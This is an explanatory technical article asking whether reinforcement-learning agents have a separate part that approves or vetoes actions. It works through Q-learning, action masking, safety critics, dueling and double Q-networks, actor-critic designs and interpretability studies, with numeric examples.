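# Do reinforcement-learning agents contain a separate component that approves or vetoes actions?

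## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns which actions to take by trial and error, without being shown the correct ones. The agent acts, its surroundings (the environment) return a number that grades the result, and the training procedure adjusts the agent so that actions with good results become more likely. The method has produced game-playing programs and robot controllers, and companies now use it to train language models to reason. The question is whether a trained agent contains a separate part that evaluates an action before the agent takes it and can block that action.

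Sokoban is a grid puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares and can never pull them. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to move right and push a box into a corner, which has one wall to the right and another above. If it does, the box can't be moved again, because walls fill the two squares from which a push could free it, and the level is lost. *PACE* (2026), a paper on decision timing in long tasks, calls this an unrecoverable deadlock.

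Neither the rules of Sokoban nor the immediate reward stops the agent from pushing a box into an empty corner, even when this makes the puzzle unsolvable. The rules forbid only pushing a box into a wall or another box. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a trained network on a version of Sokoban in which the agent loses 0.01 points on every step. It also gains 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing a box off a target, and gains another 10 when all four boxes are on targets. The agent therefore loses 0.01 points for pushing the box into the corner, the same as for a harmless step.

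So whatever stops the push must be inside the agent and must concern the future. Training may have made the push so improbable on boards of this kind that it never comes up as an option. Or the network may compute a score for every move, with the push scoring lowest. Or one part of the network may propose the push while another part predicts where it leads and blocks it. In all three cases, an observer would see the agent walk round the box.

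### The vocabulary, on one board

Suppose that, on the same board, three boxes are already on their targets and the last target is two squares below the last box. To finish, the agent should step up, step right (which puts it above the box) and push down twice.

*Reward* is the number the environment returns after a single step. Here it is −0.01 for each of the first three moves. For the last move it is 10.99, the sum of both bonuses and the usual −0.01.

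*Return* is the total reward from now until the end of the attempt, with later rewards counting for less. The *discount*, written γ, sets how much less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Bush and colleagues trained their agent with γ = 0.97, so 10 points delayed by ten steps count for about 7.4. The good route on this board has a return of about 10.0. After the push into the corner, the agent can no longer earn a bonus, and if a hundred steps remain, their small costs add up to a return of about −0.3.

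The *policy*, written π(a|s), is the rule that turns what the agent observes into a probability for each action. In modern agents it is usually a neural network. On this board, a policy might assign "up" a probability of 0.9 and "right" 0.02, and split the remaining 0.08 among the other moves.

*V(s)*, the value of a state, is the return an agent can expect from that state if it follows its policy. *Q(s,a)*, the value of an action in a state, is the return it can expect if it takes that action first and then follows its policy. V(s) is the average of the Q values for that state, weighted by how often the policy picks each action. On this board, Q(s, up) is 10.0 and Q(s, right) is −0.3 for an agent that plays well from the next move on. V(s) is therefore 10.0 if the agent always goes up in this state, and about 4.8 if it tosses a coin between up and right.

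Reward and value often differ. Haas (2023), in *The Evaluative Mind*, a philosophical essay on reinforcement learning and the mind, gives the example of making coffee. Drinking the coffee is rewarding and grinding the beans is not, but grinding has value because it leads to the cup. Stepping round the box likewise has value because of what it leads to, even though it earns no reward itself and takes two moves, each with a penalty of 0.01.

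The figures above are true values, but an agent has only estimates of them. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the usual parts of an agent as a value estimator, a policy and, optionally, a model of the environment, and warns that learned estimates may not converge to the true values. An agent could therefore have a part that evaluates the corner push but estimates its value incorrectly.

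Many agents learn a policy and a value estimate together. The *actor* is the part that picks actions, and the *critic* is the part that estimates value to train the actor. On this board, the actor would output the 0.9 for "up", and the critic would output a single number close to 10 for the whole position.

An *activation* is the number that one unit of a neural network outputs for a given input, for instance 0.7 from a unit that responds to boxes beside walls. The *hidden state* is the set of activations that a network holds between its input and its output. In a network with memory, some of it carries over from one step to the next. The Sokoban network of Bush and colleagues has three layers with memory, and the memory cells of each layer hold 32 numbers for every square of an 8×8 board, or 2,048 per layer. Two small output stages, one for the policy and one for the value estimate, take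 the same final set of activations as input. The actor and critic therefore share nearly the whole network, so a wiring diagram will not show whether one part evaluates actions that another part proposes.

### Four tests for a judging component

From here on, a *judging component* means a part of an agent that passes all four of these tests. The *proposer* is the part that generates the candidate actions or plans.

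1. **It carries information about how good a candidate is.** Something in the part must differ between the push into the corner and the walk round the box, and differ in the right direction. A unit that only registers a box next to a wall would not do, since plenty of boxes next to walls are harmless. Researchers look for such information with a probe, a small model trained to read a quantity out of a network's activations.

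2. **Someone can alter it without altering what proposes the candidates.** Suppose an experimenter disables the suspected judge (an ablation) and the agent starts pushing boxes into corners. For the part to count as separate, the same candidates must come up as before, with only their fate changed. Some agents fail here by construction. As *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* points out, the policy can be implicit in an estimator of Q-values: the agent just takes the action with the highest estimate. Nobody can then change the evaluation and leave the choice of what to put forward alone, because one computation does both jobs.

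3. **The agent uses it at decision time**, meaning the moment when the trained agent chooses an action. A part may evaluate very well and play no role at that moment. A critic that serves only to train the actor is the standard example.

4. **It can let a candidate through or block it, and does not only rank it.** A ranking that gives the corner push −0.3 and the walk 10.0 makes the push lose, but only because something better was on offer. If every other move scored −0.5, the push would win. A veto blocks the candidate outright, whatever the alternatives score.

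The blocking test is the hardest to define, and an agent design described in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) helps. The agent has a judge component that sends a signal when the agent violates a norm. The agent learns two Q-functions, one for violations and one for task reward. At each decision, it keeps only the actions that do best on violations, then chooses the one with the highest expected task reward.

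A simpler design would subtract a penalty from the reward for every violation. The paper advises against this because, when reward has no upper limit, a large enough reward outweighs any penalty. An agent that faces a penalty of 100 points and a reward of 150 will break the norm. With the two-stage choice and accurate estimates, the agent won't choose a violating action if one that breaks no norm is available, however large the reward. But when every available action breaks some norm, the filter passes the least bad ones, so a strict reader could call the design one ranking placed in front of another.

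Separability also has no sharp boundary, because in a network whose parts share most of their layers, almost any change to one part slightly affects the rest. Both tests are better treated as matters of degree, with clear cases at either end.

This is a working definition for comparing agents built in very different ways, and weaker definitions give different answers. To determine whether their Sokoban network plans, Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and if those plans influence its actions. They leave open how the agent makes the predictions. Their standard covers information and its use at decision time, but it doesn't require the evaluating part to be separate from the proposing part or able to veto actions.

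Haas defines valuation more broadly still, as the attribution of reward or value to almost anything, from objects and actions to moods, by a mechanism that runs without the person's deliberate involvement. Its function is to guide selection, but she distinguishes valuing from selecting. One of her cases is binocular rivalry, in which each eye gets a different picture and the two alternate in experience. People are more likely to see the picture they associate with a reward. This involves some evaluation, but there is no candidate action to approve or veto.

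Under Haas's definition, an agent that learns values and uses them to select actions has what the question asks about, so the answer is yes without examining the network. The stricter tests are still useful because the question is about a separate component that can approve or veto actions, and evidence that an agent evaluates actions in some way doesn't show whether it has one.

### Three questions that people run together

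Someone who asks whether agents have a separate component that judges actions may be asking whether agents *need* one. A single competent agent without such a component would refute the claim that all agents, or all agents above some level of skill, need it. Evolutionary methods give some reason to doubt the claim. They keep the policies that score well, vary them at random and repeat, and they can produce skilled behaviour without ever estimating a value. A defender of the claim can answer that this works only for fairly simple tasks, and the dispute is then about what a capable agent must be able to do.

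We can find out whether a *given trained network* has a judge only by examining that network, because training can produce structure that no designer put there. Xu and Yuksekgonul (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, report that a small subset of a language model's neurons holds information about reward. These include "value neurons", whose activations predict the value of the current state. Even if this is correct for the models they examined, it does not show that a language model needs such neurons to perform well, or that the neurons can block an action.

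Another question is whether *designers should add* a judge. They may want one even in an agent that would do its task well without it. In the norm-following agent above, the filter can lower the highest task reward the agent can achieve but cannot raise it. The designers accept this possible loss so that the agent keeps the norms. Their reasons would hold even if no network had ever developed a judge through training.

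The confusion usually involves two inferences, each of which needs its own evidence. The first is that a capable agent must need circuits that specialise in evaluation because the brain seems to have them. The second is that this capable network must therefore have them somewhere. A network can lack a component that would be useful, or contain one that it doesn't use.

The answer affects how people can oversee an agent. If an agent has a separate component that judges actions, overseers could examine that component to learn what the agent treats as good, check this against what the designers intended, and correct it without retraining everything else. If evaluation is instead spread through the whole network, an engineer who wanted to stop a Sokoban agent from pushing boxes into corners would have to change the policy itself and then check what else had changed.

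## Agents that take the action with the highest estimated value

Some agents have no policy apart from their Q-values and take the action whose Q-value is highest. The standard way to train such an agent is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that the method works under certain conditions.

### How Q-learning works

The agent starts with some initial estimates, often all zero, and corrects one of them after each step. Suppose it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. The update is:

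Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here max Q(s′,a′) is the highest estimate among the actions available in the new state. The sum r + γ max Q(s′,a′), called the *target*, is the reward the agent just received plus what it expects from then on, based on its current estimates. The bracketed term is the difference between the target and the old estimate, and the *learning rate* α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that difference the update closes.

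The tutorial chapter *Reinforcement Learning* uses a maze of five squares in a row. Reaching the left end earns 1 point, reaching the right end earns 2, and γ is 0.5. Suppose α is 0.1 and all estimates start at zero. The first time the agent steps right from the fourth square, it earns 2 points, and its estimate for that step rises to 0.2. The next time it steps right from the middle square, it earns nothing, but the best estimate in the fourth square is now 0.2, so the estimate for this step rises to 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01. After many runs, the estimates in the middle square settle at 1 for going right and 0.5 for going left. An agent that starts there goes right, although a step in either direction earns no immediate reward.

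Watkins and Dayan proved that the estimates converge to the true values of the best policy if rewards are bounded, the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. Their proof requires a table with a separate entry for every action in every state, so it doesn't cover other ways of storing the estimates, such as neural networks.

A table is impractical for video games, which have far too many possible screens. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) therefore used a neural network, the deep Q-network or DQN. Some earlier networks took a state and one action as input and returned one number, so they had to run once per action. DQN takes only the recent screen images as input and has one output for each action, which gives all the Q-values in a single pass. If the game has six actions, the network returns six numbers, and the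 agent takes the action with the largest, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains:

a = argmax Q(s,a)

*Argmax* means the action for which Q is highest. The agent usually takes this action, but with a small probability it explores by picking an action at random, so that it also tries actions whose Q is currently low.

The Q-values estimate how good each candidate action is, and the agent uses them at decision time. But evaluating and selecting are almost one operation here. Once the network has produced its six Q-values, the agent only has to pick the largest, which requires no trained parameters.

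The network has no veto, because the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, however low that value is. This is true even if the list of six actions is described as the proposer and the network as the judge. The list is a proposer only in a weak sense, since it is the same in every state.

### An approver that reads the same values

Suppose an engineer adds a module to this agent that reads the same Q-values and must approve each action before the agent takes it. If the module approves an action whenever no other action has a higher value, it will approve every action the argmax picks. It could only change the agent's behavior on exploratory steps, where it would cancel the exploration.

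A minimum threshold looks more useful. Say the approver blocks any action with a value below c, and the agent does nothing if the approver blocks its choice. There is no point in trying the second-best action, since its value is no higher. The agent therefore does nothing exactly when all its actions have values below c. The engineer could get the same behaviour without an approver, by adding a "do nothing" action and fixing its value at c. (If the best action scores exactly c, the tie has to go to that action.)

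Van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* describes a roulette experiment in which the agent can place any of 170 one-dollar bets or walk away. Nearly all the bets lose about 5 cents on average, while walking away is worth $0. With correct values, the agent walks away and needs no approver. But after 100,000 rounds of updates, with a learning rate inversely proportional to the number of updates, Q-learning estimated the value of every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. An approver with a threshold of $0 would have allowed every bet, because it would have used the same wrong estimates.

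### When an approver changes the choice

To improve on the agent's choice, an approver needs something that the Q-values lack, such as a sensor reading that the value network doesn't receive.

A second estimator can also have a different objective from the first. In *Learning to be Safe* (2020), a safety critic predicts the probability that an action will lead to failure, and the agent rules out actions for which that probability is above a set limit. The method also works with a policy trained separately from the safety critic.

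The approver may also enforce a hard constraint, such as the rules of a game. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) reports that the full action list for the strategy game Dota 2 has 1,837,080 entries. Many of these are invalid at any given moment, such as buying an item without enough gold. Safety shields also enforce hard constraints, by blocking actions that would break a stated safety rule.

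This example shows how a veto differs from a penalty. An agent has three actions, and their estimated values don't include a separate risk of failure. The last two columns subtract a penalty of λ times the risk, with λ = 10 and the risk written as a fraction.

| Action | Value | Risk | Value minus penalty | Ten times the value, minus the same penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 30% | 5 | 77 |
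| Second | 6 | 5% | 5.5 | 59.5 |
| Third | 1 | 0% | 1 | 10 |

Without an approver, the agent takes the first action. An approver that vetoes every action with a risk above 10% blocks it, so the agent takes the second. An approver that uses only the values could not cause this switch, because the first action has the highest value.

The penalty produces the same choice when λ is between 8 and 100. The second action scores higher than the first when 6 − 0.05λ > 8 − 0.3λ, which requires λ to be above 8. It scores higher than the third when 6 − 0.05λ > 1, which requires λ to be below 100.

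If the designers multiplied every reward by ten, all the values would also be ten times as large. With λ still at 10, the first action would score 77, the highest score. The veto would still block it, because the risk would still be 30%. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) lists this independence from the scale of the reward as an advantage of constraints. The norm-following agent in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* has two stages for a similar reason.

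The engineer could fix this example by multiplying λ by ten as well, but sometimes no λ makes the agent choose the same action as it would under the veto. Suppose the values are 8, 6 and 5, and the risks are 11%, 10% and 0%. With the veto, the agent again takes the second action. With a penalty, λ would have to be above 200 for the second action to score higher than the first, and below 10 for it to score higher than the third.

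The veto may not be right in this case, though. It accepts a 10% risk of failure for one extra point of value, but rejects an 11% risk outright. A penalty would instead lower an action's value gradually as its risk increased.

Penalties can also be hard to learn from. Huang and Ontañón compared penalizing invalid choices with blocking them in a simple strategy game in which a worker harvests resources. The agent chooses a unit to command by picking a square, and most squares contain no unit that it controls. On the smallest map, the best penalty did as well as blocking, with an average return of 40. On the three larger maps, blocking still gave 40, while no penalty gave more than 1.

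The veto can fail if it rejects every available action or if its estimates of risk are wrong. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020), some failures still occurred when the permitted probability of failure was zero, mainly because the network's estimates were inaccurate early in training.

It also matters whether the agent learns its values with the veto in place. Kalweit and colleagues illustrate this with two forks in a path. At the first fork, one branch leads safely to a reward of 2. The other leads to a second fork, where the agent can pass through an unsafe state to a reward of 3 or take a safe route to a reward of 1.

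Suppose an agent can take one branch at a first fork for a reward of 2, or continue to a second fork, where an unsafe route gives 3 and a safe route gives 1. If the agent learns its values without the safety constraint, it heads for the 3, and a veto at the second fork then leaves it with 1. Kalweit and colleagues instead apply the constraint inside the Q-learning update, so that the maximum in the target covers only permitted actions. The second fork is then worth 1, so the agent chooses the branch that leads to 2 at the first fork. A veto added after training can therefore keep the agent safe but leave it with less reward than it could have safely earned.

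### Any veto can be folded into the values

A short proof shows that the agents in these examples could make the same choices without a separate part that vetoes actions.

Take an agent with values Q(s,a) and a veto that blocks certain actions in each state. The agent chooses the action with the highest value among those that remain. Now define a new function:

Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) if the veto lets a through in state s

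Q′(s,a) = −∞ if the veto blocks a in state s

A blocked action has a Q′ of −∞, so it never has the highest Q′ as long as at least one action is allowed. Q′ equals Q for the allowed actions, so the same one has the highest value under both. An agent that takes the argmax of Q′, with no veto, thus makes the same choice in every state as the original agent. In the example above, the values 8, 6 and 1 become −∞, 6 and 1, and both agents take the action valued at 6.

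If the veto can block every action, the original agent must have some default, and Q′ gives that default a finite value. The state must include a record of past events if the veto depends on them.

Conversely, any agent that takes the argmax of its values behaves like a proposer that lists every action and a judge that blocks all but the best. An observer therefore cannot tell from input-output behaviour whether an agent has a separate judging part, however many situations they try. The scaling test can expose a fixed penalty, but an agent with folded values and an agent with a veto both pass it, because ten times −∞ is still −∞. Attempts to infer an agent's values from its behaviour face the same kind of ambiguity.

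There is still a difference inside the agent, because Q′, unlike Q, is not an estimate of return. The first action in the example would still bring a return of 8 if the agent took it. Someone who could read both Q and Q′ would learn that the agent expects a good return from an action it never takes, but they could not recover the 8 from Q′ alone.

Engineers routinely use this kind of folding, including in agents that learn action probabilities directly instead of Q-values. The network in such an agent gives each action a score, called a logit, and a formula turns the logits into probabilities. Engineers usually block an action by replacing its logit with a very large negative number, such as −100,000,000, as Huang and Ontañón describe. Four actions with equal logits each have a probability of 25%. If the third is invalid, its probability falls to almost zero and the others rise to 33% each.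 *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) uses negative infinity instead. Huang and Ontañón prove that training can treat this *mask* as a function inside the policy, even though it looks like an outside check.

They also removed the mask after training, an intervention that can reveal things observation alone can't. The average return in the harvesting game fell from 40 to about 34 on the smallest map and to about 17 on the largest. On the largest map, the agent now made an invalid choice of unit about 150 times per episode of at most 200 steps. So the network had not learned everything in the mask.

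The network had learned part of the task, since a random choice on that map picks a valid unit only about once in 300 tries. But it had relied on the mask for the rest. This makes sense because training updates with the mask don't directly raise or lower the logit of a blocked action.

Training can also build a veto into the value estimates. In *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Seurin, Preux and Pietquin (2019) studied agents whose environment rejects certain actions, as when a robot's controller blocks commands that would move a motor beyond its range. They gave DQN an extra training term that teaches the network to avoid actions rejected by an external mask, and the agent ran into the constraints less often during learning. The better a network learns to avoid these actions, the fewer the mask has to block. If the network learned to avoid all of them, the mask would still be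 a separate component but would never change the agent's choice.

### Two designs that seem to separate evaluation from choice

Dueling networks have a separate part for the value of the state. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, split the later layers of a Q-network into two streams. One outputs V(s), a single number for the state. The other outputs an *advantage* A(s,a) for each action, which measures how much better or worse that action is than the baseline V(s). The network then combines them:

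Q(s,a) = V(s) + [ A(s,a) − average of A over all actions ]

Without the subtraction, the network could add 100 to V and take 100 from every advantage, and the Q-values would stay the same, so training could not determine what either stream should output. With the subtraction, the Q-values 8, 6 and 1 split into a V of 5 and advantages of 3, 1 and −4.

The two streams specialise. In the racing game Enduro, the value stream's output depended on the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear, and on the score. The advantage stream's output depended on the image mainly when a car was directly in front, which is when steering matters.

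The value stream adds the same number to every action's score, so it can't change which action scores highest, though a researcher who found it might mistake it for a component that judges actions. If someone set V to zero after training, the three actions would score 3, 1 and −4, and the first would still be chosen. Wang and colleagues note that the advantage stream is enough for choosing actions. That stream ranks the actions and the agent takes the top one, as it does with the outputs of an ordinary DQN.

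The split can speed up learning. Wang and colleagues compared the two designs in a simple maze of corridors, where they could calculate the true values. With five actions, both learned at about the same speed. When they added more actions that did nothing, the dueling network learned faster, because it could learn the value of a state once and share it across similar actions. *An Analysis of Action-Value Temporal-Difference* (2025) introduces a regularised version of the dueling network that clearly outperforms the original on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games.

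Double Q-learning comes closer to having one component that proposes an action and another that evaluates it. Van Hasselt designed it to correct the kind of error that made roulette look profitable. When an agent takes the maximum of several inaccurate estimates, it tends to pick one that is too high. In a simple case where all m actions are equally good and the errors are uniformly random between −1 and 1, the maximum is too high by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average, or about 0.71 for six actions (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015, *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*). The Q-learning target contains such a maximum, so the error spreads to the estimates for earlier states.

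Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates, Q₁ and Q₂, and trains them on different experiences. To update Q₁, it first finds the action a* that Q₁ rates highest in the next state, and then uses the value that Q₂ gives to that action:

Q₁(s,a) ← Q₁(s,a) + α [ r + γ Q₂(s′,a*) − Q₁(s,a) ]

If Q₁ rates a* too highly by chance, Q₂ probably doesn't share the error. At other steps the two swap roles.

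In Double Q-learning, one estimator selects an action and another evaluates it, but only during the training update. A low value from the second estimator lowers the training target; it doesn't block the action or make the first estimator choose another. When acting, van Hasselt's version averages the two estimates for each action and, apart from exploration, takes the action with the highest average. The agent therefore chooses from a single set of values, like any other Q-learner.

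The neural-network versions differ mainly in how independent the two estimators are. Double DQN, by van Hasselt and colleagues, selects an action with the current network and evaluates it with an older copy of that network. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) point out that the copy shares many of the current network's errors. They instead train two sets of Q-values in a network with shared layers. Their agent, which acts on the average of the two sets during training, beat Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games and reduced overestimation further.

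Double Q-learning trains two value estimators, Q₁ and Q₂, and uses each to evaluate actions chosen by the other. These evaluations affect the agent's choices only through what it learns. A designer could add a veto by having Q₁ propose an action at decision time and blocking it if Q₂'s estimate of its value is too low. This veto would not be redundant, because Q₂ learns from different experiences.

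## Actor-critic agents, whose critic teaches but does not choose

The critic, a whole component of an actor-critic agent, affects the agent's choices only through training, as the second estimator does in Double Q-learning. It looks more like a judge than anything in a Q-learner does, because it only evaluates, but in the standard design the trained agent can run without it.

### Where the split comes from

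The actor-critic design began as a way to learn from delayed feedback. *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983) describes a system of two simple units that learned to balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart. The only feedback was a failure signal when the pole fell past a certain angle or the cart hit the end of its track. By then the system had made many pushes, and the signal did not indicate which had caused the failure.

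One unit chose the pushes and adjusted its rule for choosing them. The other, the critic, learned from the failure signals to grade each push immediately. If a push turned a safe position into a dangerous one, the critic predicted a worse outcome, and the first unit could learn from the change in prediction without waiting for the pole to fall.

*Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia* (Barto, 1995) explains how the critic's feedback teaches the actor to act for the long term. The actor only has to learn which actions bring good feedback at the next moment, because that feedback includes a prediction of later rewards.

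He also describes the critic's output as a score for the action the actor has just taken. An approver would have to evaluate an action before the agent takes it, but this score comes afterwards.

### One update, with numbers

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for completing a level and nothing otherwise. In some state, the critic predicts a value of 0.6, and the actor gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The agent happens to pick the second action and goes on to complete the level. The training procedure then estimates the advantage of that action as the return minus the prediction:

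A = G − V(s) = 1 − 0.6 = +0.4

The attempt went better than the critic predicted, so the update makes the action more likely. It changes the actor's parameters θ as follows:

θ ← θ + α A ∇ log π(a|s)

The term ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction in which to change the parameters to raise the log-probability of the chosen action fastest. For simplicity, let the parameters be the three logits and let α be 1. The logit of the second action rises by 0.4 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.28. The other two fall by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. This raises the probability of the second action from 0.30 to about 0.40.

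If the agent had failed the level, the advantage would have been 0 − 0.6 = −0.6, and the probability would have dropped to about 0.18. The critic learns from the same attempt. With a learning rate of 0.1, the success would move its prediction from 0.6 to 0.64.

The actor could learn from the return of 1 without the subtraction. The average update over many attempts would point in the same direction, because a baseline that depends only on the state cancels out. But individual updates would usually vary more, so learning would be slower. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used version of the method, also removes the incentive to change an action's probability too much in one round of updates.

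In longer tasks, the procedure usually mixes observed rewards with the critic's later predictions. Salla and Stepputtis (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, work through a case with two steps, which earn 0.1 and 0.7. The critic predicts 0.2 for the first state and 0.3 for the second, and γ is 0.9. Each step has its own prediction error:

First step: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.17

Second step: 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4

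*Generalized advantage estimation* adds these errors, multiplying each later one by γλ for every step after the first, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. With λ = 0.8, the advantage of the first action is 0.17 + 0.72 × 0.4 = 0.458. With λ = 1, it would be 0.53, which is the full discounted return of 0.73 minus the prediction of 0.2.

So the training procedure can grade an action only after the agent has taken it and reached a new state. Before that, the critic gives one number for the current state, whichever action the agent is about to take. Even if an engineer connected the critic's output to the agent's decision, it could not favour one of the three actions over another unless the agent could also predict the state each action leads to.

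### Replacing the critic's output in a trained agent

Salla and Stepputtis prove that the critic's output has no effect on the behaviour of their trained agent. The agent's encoder turns each observation into a list of numbers, which the network then refines up to eight times. After each refinement, three small output stages take the list as input. The first gives action probabilities, the second, the critic, predicts the value, and the third gives a probability of stopping there. When the trained agent runs, it stops at the first refinement where the stopping probability is above 0.5, or at the eighth, and draws its action from the action probabilities given after that refinement.

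By their Proposition 4, replacing the value predictions with arbitrary functions of the same list does not change where the agent stops, the probability of each action or the expected return, as long as the encoder, the refining block, the action outputs, the stopping outputs and the stopping rule stay the same.

The proof starts with a single decision. The observation and the encoder are the same as before, so the first list is too. Each later list is also the same, because an unchanged block computes it from the previous one. The action and stopping outputs depend only on these lists, so they don't change either. The agent therefore acts with the same probabilities in its first state, and the probabilities for the next state and reward are also the same. The same argument applies at every later step.

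For example, suppose the stopping probabilities after the first three refinements are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.25. The agent stops after the second because 0.6 is above 0.5. It would still stop there if someone changed the value prediction at that point to −1,000.

The argument applies to any agent in which no connection runs from the value output to the action. That includes ordinary actor-critic agents, which have an action output and a value output side by side.

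However, it applies only to a frozen agent that doesn't use the value predictions in its stopping rule or choice of action. Salla and Stepputtis point out that changing the value targets during training is a different intervention, which can alter the layers that the actor uses.

The proposition also does not cover the layers before the outputs. The action stage and the value stage take the same list as input, so earlier layers could do some evaluation that influences the action. If an experimenter deletes the value output and behaviour does not change, this confirms only that the action stage does not use that output.

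The critic's output is easy to place on the four tests. It carries information about how good a state is, but not about candidate actions. It is fully separable, because it can be changed after training without changing the actor. It plays no role at decision time, so it cannot block an action.

### When the actor and critic share layers

Designers often give the actor and critic a shared network, especially when the input is an image. Moon, Lee and Song (2022), in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, note that what the network learns for one task can help with the other, and that a single network needs less memory and trains faster. But the two training objectives can change the shared layers in different directions and by different amounts.

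Training the value output therefore changes the actor, even though the actor never reads that output. In a simulated block-stacking task with rare events, Salla and Stepputtis's agent scored 0.592, against 0.558 for comparison agents with a fixed number of refinements. When they tested its components separately, most of this gain came from training the network to predict value after every refinement. The gain was modest, and separately tuned agents with only one refinement scored higher, at 0.634.

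*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an older study, shows how closely the two outputs can depend on the same features. The researchers trained a network with PPO to play CoinRun, a platform game where the agent must reach a coin while avoiding enemies and buzzsaws. The last layer has ten units, one for the value and nine for the actions. Since the coin is the only reward, the value is roughly the probability of completing the level.

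The researchers traced which features in an earlier layer raised or lowered the value estimate. Coins usually raised it, and buzzsaws and enemies usually lowered it. They then edited the weights so that later layers no longer received the main buzzsaw feature. After the edit, the agent failed 12.76% of levels because of a buzzsaw, up from 0.37%, while failures from other causes hardly changed. The edited network must still have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws, because the original agent failed 32.20% of levels because of a buzzsaw when the buzzsaws were invisible.

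Hilton and colleagues found the buzzsaw feature through its effect on the value estimate, and removing it changed what the agent did. But the edit would have had the same effect if the actor and critic each used the feature separately, so it doesn't show that the agent avoided buzzsaws because it evaluated them as bad. A feature that only detects buzzsaws also fails the information test, for the same reason as a Sokoban unit that only detects a box next to a wall.

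Some errors in the value estimate give a little more evidence. The network once responded to the agent's own crouching figure as if it were a buzzsaw, and its estimate fell from 94% to 85% for a single time step. Another time, it responded to a shape in the background as if it were a coin, and the estimate rose from 95% to 98%. Neither error affected the agent's behaviour. That fits a critic that plays no part in choosing actions, but Hilton and colleagues attribute it to how brief the errors were, so the evidence is weak.

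With language models, sharing layers between the actor and critic carries an extra risk, because the actor starts with abilities that training could damage. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models of up to 6.7 billion parameters to write summaries that people prefer. They gave the value function its own network, the same size as the policy, because updates to a shared network could partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training. They report a comparison of the two designs to support this choice. The value network started as a copy of the reward model, a network trained to predict which of two summaries a person would prefer.

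The critic's role is easier to see when the policy and critic are separate networks. The trained system needs only the policy to write summaries, so a user can delete the value network and its billions of parameters.

### What each part encodes

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, examined what changes when the actor and critic stop sharing layers. They trained agents with three actor-critic algorithms, including PPO, on Procgen, a set of 16 video games whose levels a program generates at random. They then measured the *mutual information* between the network's activations and four other quantities. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

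I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the activations say nothing about the quantity, I is zero.

For PPO, these are the changes relative to an agent with shared layers:

| What the activations give information about | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The return from this point on | +37% | +41% |
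| Which action the agent took between two consecutive observations | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two observations are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

When the actor and critic had separate networks, the critic encoded more about value, how the game unfolds and the particular level, while the actor encoded more about actions and almost nothing about which observation follows which. Separating the networks also improved performance enough that a PPO agent with separate networks did better than one with a shared network and four times as many parameters.

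The +37% for the actor is odd because nothing trained the separate actor to predict value. Its activations still carried more information about value than those of the shared network. Garcin and colleagues considered whether the actor had become better at extracting this information or its observations contained more of it. Their results support the second explanation, because the amount of this information in the observations had risen, while the fraction that the actor retained had not changed significantly.

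The critic seems to have caused the rise through the advantages it helps compute, which steered the policy towards parts of the game that were informative about value. A critic can thus influence what the agent does during training, and some changes that improved the critic's predictions made the agent perform worse. Probe results also need careful interpretation, since value information in an actor may simply reflect what the agent has observed.

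Garcin and colleagues use an imaginary assembly line to show how much the actor's needs can differ from the critic's. An agent inspects parts one at a time and accepts or rejects each. It gets a higher reward for a correct decision than for a mistake, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective part.

They define an ideal representation as the most compressed one that still allows the best possible performance on the task. The actor's ideal representation has just two states, "accept" and "reject". The critic's has one state for each possible value, and under the best policy the value depends on how many parts remain.

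Suppose a correct decision earns 1 point, there is no discounting and three parts remain. An agent that never makes a mistake will earn 3 more points whether the current part is good or defective, so the critic can predict the value perfectly without keeping any information about that part.

An actor that had only the critic's ideal representation could not tell good parts from defective ones. The best it could do is reject every part, which keeps the episode going, so an optimal policy needs more information than this representation contains. The actor's ideal representation doesn't record how many parts remain, so an agent can act perfectly on this task without representing the value of its situation.

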